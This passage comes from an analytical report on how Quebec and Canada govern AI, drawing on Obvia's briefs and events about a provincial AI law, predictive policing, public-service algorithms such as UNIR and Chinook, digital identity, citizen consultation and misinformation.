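- a temporary steering committee to help draft the rules and respond to urgent cases;
- continuing public participation and periodic review by the legislature;
- enough money to make all this work.

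The group found the European model the most promising and gave technical standards a key role alongside the law. One person it consulted represented Canada on ISO's AI standards and had co-founded an AI company, Moov AI. This gives some support to the law hub's worry about industry influence, though one person's job does not show that industry has sole control.

Obvia's response came in March 2024 from its directorate for working with public bodies. Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l’égard de l’IA* (2024) ("Quebec takes a position on AI") endorsed a Quebec AI law, on the grounds that it would give companies legal certainty and involve citizens. It also asked for help for small firms and more public education. (It calls the federal bill "C-17", apparently by mistake.)

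This endorsement offers less independent support than it appears to, because Obvia was largely agreeing with its own people. Obvia describes itself as a key participant in the consultation. The passage it quotes in favour of a law comes from the working group's report. Anne-Sophie Hulin, who co-wrote that report, held a research chair that Obvia co-sponsored. The group also consulted Gautrais and Gambs, who led the law hub with Hulin in 2025. Obvia's advice that the government seek more support from researchers is reasonable, but following it would benefit Obvia.

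The government has acted mostly on its own use of AI. In a news release, the Gouvernement du Québec presented a new centre of AI expertise for the public service as a response to the council's report. On legislation, it promises "work to determine" a suitable legal framework in its *Synthèse des mesures clés 2024-2026* ("Summary of key measures"). A minister issued a statement of principles for public bodies in June 2024, then replaced it in December 2025 through *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025), a ministerial order published in the Gazette officielle du Québec. None of these is the framework law that the working group recommended, and private companies could ignore the principles. The law hub complained in 2025 that some of Quebec's recent ethical frameworks were so soft that people had taken them as a refusal to legislate.

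### Can AI make the law predictable?

In 2025 the law professors Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie presented their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) at one of the law hub's reading circles. They use "legal singularity" to mean a future in which AI has removed most uncertainty about what the law requires. They argue that uncertainty persists because rules are ambiguous, law lags behind social change and people can process only so much information. Machine learning can search huge numbers of legal texts for patterns, which would make rulings easier to predict and raise the minimum quality of legal reasoning. People without lawyers could then understand their legal position.

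The respondent, Patrick Garon-Sayegh, praised the book's clarity but found it technocratic. According to Obvia's law hub, he objected that Aidid and Alarie reduce law to information and prediction. In his view, the rule of law is also valuable because people debate what the law ought to be, and a forecast leaves out that debate.

Both positions apply to the Metro case. The CAI relied on several of its own earlier biometrics rulings, so software trained on them might well have predicted the 2025 ban. Metro could have used that prediction before designing its pilot, and a small grocer without a legal department would benefit even more from one. But Metro now disputes whether the CAI reads article 44 correctly. Software might predict an 80% chance that the court will side with the CAI, but that is not a reason for the judge to do so. If judges deferred to such forecasts, past readings of the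 law would become harder to overturn just because they were common. Prediction therefore seems much safer for advising the parties than for guiding the court.

Another circle discussed Hubert Guillaud's *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society", 2025). Guillaud thinks public debate focuses too much on data protection and too little on what institutions choose to calculate. His French examples include the family benefits agency's risk scores, which he says have led to unfair accusations of fraud. Benjamin Lehaire, the respondent, added that digital systems can impose behaviour more effectively than law does, while leaving each person to face an automated decision alone. Both wanted stronger collective rights and legal bans on the most harmful uses. Their argument applies to Law 25, which gives individuals rights over their own information but does little for groups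 disadvantaged by a lawful calculation.

### Policing

Obvia's law hub draws its account of AI in policing mainly from a panel on AI audits that it held with the ethics hub. Gambs moderated, and the speakers included Manon Aigoin, a doctoral student in criminology. The account doesn't identify who made which point or name any police force or product. It is best read as an informed description of risks, not as evidence of how often they occur in Quebec.

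One risk is a feedback loop. The more police target a group, the more often its members appear in police databases, which can then justify targeting them again. For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If software sends 60% of patrols to the first district, and officers detect offences in proportion to the time they spend in each, next year's records will again show a 60–40 split. The software will look accurate, although it has only reproduced the original imbalance. If the police respond by moving still more patrols to the first district, the gap will grow.

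Another concern is that the few existing evaluations of these tools come from the vendors, who have an interest in good results. Police often buy the tools from private companies, some outside Quebec. The Metro suppliers could not explain their own products, which suggests that a vendor may also not know how well its system performs.

The panel also pointed out that correcting an error does not undo the harm. A person arrested after a false match has already entered the justice system. Even if the police later admit the mistake, the arrest can affect the person's record, add to stigma and make later proceedings more likely. Most people do not know that an AI tool has singled them out, or whether a human or a machine made the decision, so it is hard for them to challenge it. This is a good reason to put more effort into checks before an arrest than into appeals afterwards.

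The most radical criticism came from outside Obvia, in Félix Tréguer's *Technopolice* (2024). Tréguer argues that drones, predictive software, automated video surveillance and facial recognition do not really reduce crime, but amplify state violence and spread surveillance through the city. He also traces the ties between the security industry, the interior ministry and the regulators meant to supervise them. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who holds a Canada Research Chair in cyber-resilience, responded to him at the hub's reading circle.

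According to the hub's summary, the discussion highlighted how weak the legal safeguards are compared with the power of these tools, often requiring little more than proportionality or minimal transparency. It called for effective checks on police power and, where necessary, bans on certain surveillance technologies. The summary does not show how far Dupont accepted Tréguer's claims about crime and state violence, and the call for bans is not an official Obvia position.

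The Metro rulings support part of this criticism. When the CAI weighed benefits against intrusion, it found the collection justified despite its doubts about accuracy. The flat requirement of consent has kept the cameras from scanning customers' faces, and Metro could not satisfy it by showing that the technology was useful.

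## What does Obvia say AI does to public services and democratic debate?

Obvia's fullest account of how AI might affect people who need social assistance is its July 2026 brief to Quebec's ombudsman. These people have only one government to ask for help, so they can't go elsewhere as shoppers who object to a store's cameras usually can.

In the brief, Nantel and colleagues report that Quebec's public register of AI in government lists 258 algorithms. Some are meant to help prevent students from dropping out. Revenu Québec, the tax agency, has one that identifies files that may not comply with tax rules. The total is a poor measure of how much these algorithms affect people, because a tool that sorts mail would count the same as one that triggers a tax audit.

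They also cite a 2025 NETendances survey by the Académie de la transformation numérique, in which nearly 45% of respondents were not in favour of the Quebec government using AI. They conclude that public acceptance is fragile. That seems fair, though the figure doesn't show how many of the rest approve and how many have no opinion.

### Four levels of digital divide

Nantel and colleagues distinguish four kinds of inequality that can keep people from public services:

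1. **Access:** whether people have a device and a connection.
2. **Use:** whether they have the skills to use them.
3. **Benefits:** what they gain from being online, for example in education, work or health.
4. **Representation:** whether they appear in the data and have a part in designing the tools.

Representation matters most for AI, because a system that forecasts needs from an online service's records has data only on the people who already use it. Suppose 1,000 people in a region qualify for a benefit and 700 apply online. One in ten of those 700 needs help from an employee, compared with six in ten of the 300 who stay offline. In total, 250 people need help, but a system that applied the online rate to everyone would forecast 100. More data from the same website would not correct the error, and if the ministry closed service counters because of the forecast, it would have even less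 data on the people offline.

Too much data about a group can also harm it, as in the feedback loop in policing. Nantel and colleagues warn that automated services may target people whom racial profiling has left over-represented in justice data.

Their main remedy is to keep offline services, provided they are equivalent to the online ones. If paper applications take longer or cost more, the people who depend on them get a second-class service. A ministry could check this fairly easily by publishing waiting times for both paper and online applications.

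### The UNIR case

UNIR is software that Quebec's Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale recently introduced to manage files. The ministry fully digitizes each file. An algorithm divides the work into tasks, sets their order and sends them to available employees anywhere in Quebec. Claimants no longer have an assigned caseworker. In March 2026 the television programme *Enquête* reported on the system's failures, and Obvia then held a webinar on UNIR at the request of community groups.

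Nantel and colleagues describe claimants who have to explain their situation again to each new employee, which can be humiliating. They also mention reports of delays, administrative errors and lost documents. They give no figures on how often these problems occur or whether the previous system had fewer of them.

Nantel and colleagues present UNIR as an example of automated decision-making, but most of what they describe is the automated distribution of work. Claimants could also have lost their caseworkers under a simple queue with no AI. This distinction affects the remedy, because testing the algorithm for bias would not give anyone a caseworker back. The ministry could keep the software and still assign each complex file to one person. Nantel and colleagues warn against confusing AI with other kinds of automation, yet they write of people harmed by the algorithm's errors without describing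 any such error.

### Efficiency, consistency and their price

The Quebec government's case for AI, as Nantel and colleagues report it, is that it can make public services more efficient and decisions more consistent. Consistency has real value to claimants, since two people in the same situation should not get different answers because they reached different employees. Obvia does not ask the government to give up these aims. Its recommendations fall into four groups:

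- **Inclusion:** start from needs that people on the ground have expressed, reach those who are far from digital services, and keep equivalent offline options.
- **Transparency and data protection:** set clear limits on subcontracting, allow independent audits, assess privacy risks from the design stage, and respect Indigenous peoples' principles for governing their own data.
- **Trust and participation:** explain the systems' benefits and limits, and create permanent forums where citizens can discuss them.
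- **Fairness and human control:** train public servants, give people a clear way to contest errors, and keep someone accountable throughout a system's life.

Some of Obvia's conditions would use up part of the savings that justify automation, because equivalent offline services and appeals both need staff. Nantel and colleagues don't estimate this cost or test the government's claims about efficiency, so the brief doesn't show whether a system like UNIR would still save money under them.

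Consistency also has a drawback, because when software misapplies a rule, the mistake affects everyone's files rather than just those handled by one employee. A correction to the software reaches just as many files, but somebody has to notice the problem first, which makes the right to contest errors one of Obvia's most important requests.

Training may achieve less than Obvia hopes. Caroline Lequesne, an outside researcher who spoke at an Obvia event in 2024, agreed that employees need training, but said that high productivity targets leave them little opportunity to question a tool. Landrys (2025) reports her remarks in *Synthèse des Rencontres inégalités et intelligence artificielle* ("Summary of the meetings on inequality and artificial intelligence"). Lequesne's point suggests that a ministry would also have to give trained staff enough time per file to disagree with the software.

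### Digital identity

Quebec's national digital identity law, Bill 82, received assent on October 28, 2025. It puts the minister of cybersecurity and digital technology in charge of a central system that people could use to prove who they are when dealing with the government. In a January 2025 brief on the bill, Obvia asked the government to justify any use of private contractors, say where it would store the data, and describe the system in enough detail for outside experts to audit it.

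Saba and Langlois credit Obvia with helping to shape the bill, partly because Langlois sat on the ministry's advisory committee. But nine months after the bill became law, Nantel and colleagues still found little information about how the identity would work, who would supply it or where the data would be kept. Obvia may have influenced other parts of the bill, but it evidently had not gotten the openness it asked for.

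Storing the data in Quebec would not remove the risk. Under the US Cloud Act, the American government can compel companies with ties to the United States to hand over data they hold abroad. Nantel and colleagues see a contradiction between Quebec's stated goal of digital sovereignty and its choice of an American company, Epic Systems, to supply software for its digital health record. They recommend great caution with foreign suppliers, but not a ban.

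An Obvia survey of 2,020 people found that 12.3% were fully open to using a digital identity, 64.7% were open under certain conditions, and 23.1% were not open at all. After the researchers proposed conditions in two rounds, the share open to using one rose to nearly 95%. Better security was the most persuasive condition, followed by shorter waits for services. The 95% figure measures support for a hypothetical service that meets people's conditions, so it is weak evidence of how many would accept the one the government builds.

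Respondents also wanted their information held in fewer places and every service available from one place. Nantel and colleagues warn that centralized data would make it easier for the government to profile people by their health, movements or finances. A single login doesn't require a single database, so a careful design could partly address both the respondents' wishes and this concern, but outsiders can't check the design until the government publishes it.

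### Who gets into Canada

A person who has the final say may still defer to a machine. Nantel and colleagues call this automation bias and give the example of Chinook, a system used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the federal immigration department. They write that Chinook sorts applications by risk, and that officers see the risk level without knowing what produced it. The system reportedly led to more refusals, especially of study permits.

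Danièle Bélanger, an Obvia member at Université Laval, has studied the system in more depth. In *Revisiting ‘who gets in’* (2025), she and Bergevin-Estable analysed the content of government documents, many obtained through access-to-information requests, and focused on Chinook, which the department introduced in 2018 for temporary immigration files. Officers still make the final decision, but Bélanger and Bergevin-Estable argue that automated tools change how officers use their discretion, and so significantly alter who gets in. They are also concerned about procedural fairness for people who appeal a refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), an outside study of Canada's visa triage, points out that appeals are already difficult because legal recourse is more complicated when a case crosses borders.

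Documents are good evidence of how the department organized its officers' work, but weaker evidence that officers refused people they would otherwise have accepted. To show that, a researcher would need to compare similar applications with and without the tool.

The federal government defended its tools in a November 2024 answer in Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2024). It said the tools identify and approve routine applications, sort other files, flag possible risks for an officer to investigate, and do not use opaque AI. This leaves officers with the harder cases. If software approved 60 of 100 applications and officers refused 20 of the other 40, the officers' refusal rate would be 50%, while the overall rate would be 20%. A higher refusal rate among officers would therefore not prove bias, but a higher overall rate would be much more troubling if the applicants had not otherwise changed.

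According to Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*, IRCC's AI strategy treats self-learning systems as generally unsuitable for administrative decisions because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't resolve Bélanger and Bergevin-Estable's concern, because even a simple rule could sway an officer who sees the words "high risk" and has a long queue of files.

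### What Obvia asked of Ottawa

Obvia's October 2025 submission to the federal government makes similar points in more general terms. Saba and Langlois recommend that Ottawa align with UNESCO's framework for AI ethics and work with provinces, universities and civil society to apply it. Obvia leads the Quebec research committee for UNESCO's assessment of how ready governments are for AI. On data protection, Saba and Langlois want a "proactive and interdisciplinary approach" to cybersecurity in every project that affects the public. It would be hard to oppose this recommendation or to tell whether a department had followed it.

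They propose combining legislation with voluntary standards for disclosure. The requirements would depend on how automated a system is and how far its effects reach. But most of that passage is about companies reporting on their workforce and on environmental and social matters. It does not list what a company would have to disclose about an AI system, such as its error rates.

It is unclear how much of this Ottawa has adopted. The 2025 federal strategy falls short of the mix that Saba and Langlois wanted if, as the law hub says, it relies on technical standards alone. The digital regulator that the government was planning in July 2026 comes closer, but that doesn't show that Obvia's submission influenced the plan.

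### Consulting citizens, before or after the decision

Obvia took part in the federal consultation, but one of its directors, Karine Gentelet, publicly objected to how the government ran it. In October 2025 she joined more than 160 organizations and experts in signing an open letter. According to Obvia (2026), critics thought industry had too many seats on the government's task force, 30 days was too short for comments, and the survey focused too much on economics. A coalition of civil society groups then ran its own consultation from January 21 to March 15, 2026. It offered guides for community discussions and promised to publish all submissions and share them with the government.

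The coalition's version was slower and more open, but the government had not asked for it and had no duty to act on it. This is a serious weakness by Obvia's own standard. Obvia's *Participation citoyenne et gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025) ("Citizen participation and inclusive AI governance"), a briefing note for public bodies, warns that consultation on the margins of real decisions has no significant effect and can eventually erode trust. The common traps it lists include ignoring the results and using participation to improve an organization's image. In those cases, a consultation may do little more than legitimize what officials have already decided.

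One test of a public consultation is what citizens can still change when it takes place. Quebec announced a consultation on digital identity and AI in October 2024 but cancelled it, so citizens had no say through that process before the law passed a year later. According to Obvia, Montpellier, in France, did better because a citizens' convention there led to a data and AI strategy and an ethics committee for sensitive projects. That outcome doesn't show whether the convention could have stopped a project the city wanted.

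The July 2026 brief does not fully meet the same test. Nantel and colleagues want citizens to help judge whether AI is needed at all, but they conclude that the question is under what conditions government should use it, not whether it should. Many of the 45% who were not in favour might prefer to discuss whether government should use AI.

A small study of transport in the Montreal area suggests that officials and citizens may understand participation differently. Nono Defo (2026), then a master's student, interviewed 24 people for *Leviers de renforcement de l’implication citoyenne dans la gouvernance de l’IA* ("Ways to strengthen citizen involvement in AI governance"), which Obvia published as a student paper. Six were from local government, six from research, six from the public and six from organizations that supply AI for transport. He used software to count how often each person raised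 six themes, including digital education, rewards for taking part and shared decision-making.

The themes that stood out were the format of participation, digital education and the inclusion of marginalized groups. Shared decision-making was not among them. Nono Defo concludes that officials saw participation mainly as a problem of access and ability, and less as one of power. Some officials thought citizens exclude themselves because AI looks too complicated. Citizens asked for more accessible and continuous formats, such as neighbourhood committees, which Nono Defo reads as a wish for real influence.

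The study is useful for finding ideas but cannot rank them reliably. Participants came through referrals from other participants, and Nono Defo acknowledges that 24 people may not represent such a large region. The number of times people mentioned an idea also doesn't show whether it would work. A city could adopt all three leading ideas, with lively workshops, good courses and a diverse group of participants, and still make its decision before hearing from them.

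Better information would help people take part, but a register of government algorithms may not provide it. Obvia and the non-profit Communautique ran a project on how citizens want to discuss public AI, which included a workshop on Quebec's register. Afterward, one participant said that AI was far more common than they had thought, that they did not understand its role in services, and that they saw no transparency. The project's advice to use concrete cases seems right, since people can judge the loss of a caseworker more easily than an entry in a database.

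### Misinformation, elections and the news

Obvia's work on democratic debate covers risks in much more depth than measured effects. Colette Brin co-leads the Arts, Media and Cultural Diversity hub, which has a chapter in Obvia's 2026 Status Report. The chapter's media pages are mostly about the news business. They describe publishers that sell AI companies the right to use their articles, and others that sue. Agence France-Presse, for example, has signed deals with Mistral and Perplexity, while *La Presse* and a group of Canadian media that includes CBC/Radio-Canada have taken OpenAI to court. Publishers can also block the programs that collect their articles, but some get through, and blocking can make a site harder to find in search engines.

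This conflict matters for democracy because publishers' revenue pays for reporting. The lawsuits and deals are documented, but the harm to that revenue is the plaintiffs' allegation. The hub gives no estimate of the harm or of any resulting loss of news coverage.

The hub also reviews a dispute over whether journalists exaggerate what AI can do. Some researchers find the coverage too favourable and think it distorts regulation, while others find that it includes critics and reports harms. The hub does not settle the dispute and notes that researchers lack a common framework for studying it.

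The same chapter does give figures for synthetic content in its pages on culture. The music service Deezer reported that AI generated 28% of the tracks uploaded each day, up from 18% a few months earlier, and one estimate put AI-generated content at about 21% of what is published on YouTube. These figures measure how much AI content is published, and Deezer's covers only music. They don't show how many people saw a false political video, believed it or changed their vote.

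The ethics hub deals more directly with politics. In 2026 it warned that misleading texts and manipulated images weaken trust in information and threaten democracy. It named deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and microtargeting (tailoring political messages to individuals) as potential abuses, but did not measure their effects. Its source was a 2024 report by IVADO and CEIMIA, two other Montreal AI organizations, which also produced a code of conduct for political parties in 2026.

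Saba and Langlois list more specialized work by Obvia's members. Brin and Nadia Naffi co-wrote a 2021 report on misinformation in the first wave of COVID-19. Naffi and various colleagues later reviewed educational projects against deepfakes, compiled incidents reported in the media along with laws and technical defences, and examined the risks for older adults. Obvia also published a briefing note on disinformation and microtargeting in 2025. Judging by Saba and Langlois's descriptions, the deepfake studies mainly cover how to respond. Inventories of incidents, laws and defences can help a teacher or regulator, but the incidents that reach the news are likely to be the most striking ones, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common deepfakes are or how much harm they do.

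To measure persuasion, researchers could show a fake video to some people chosen at random, show the others something else, and compare their beliefs several weeks later. The effect on an election would be harder to measure, because researchers would also need to know who saw the video outside the experiment and whether it changed anyone's vote. Saba and Langlois ask the Canadian government to fund research on algorithmic disinformation, which would help measure these effects. They also want AI-generated content to be traceable and those who produce and spread it to be accountable. Traceability would probably work best for companies that label their output willingly, because people who set out to deceive voters have good reason to use tools that leave no label.
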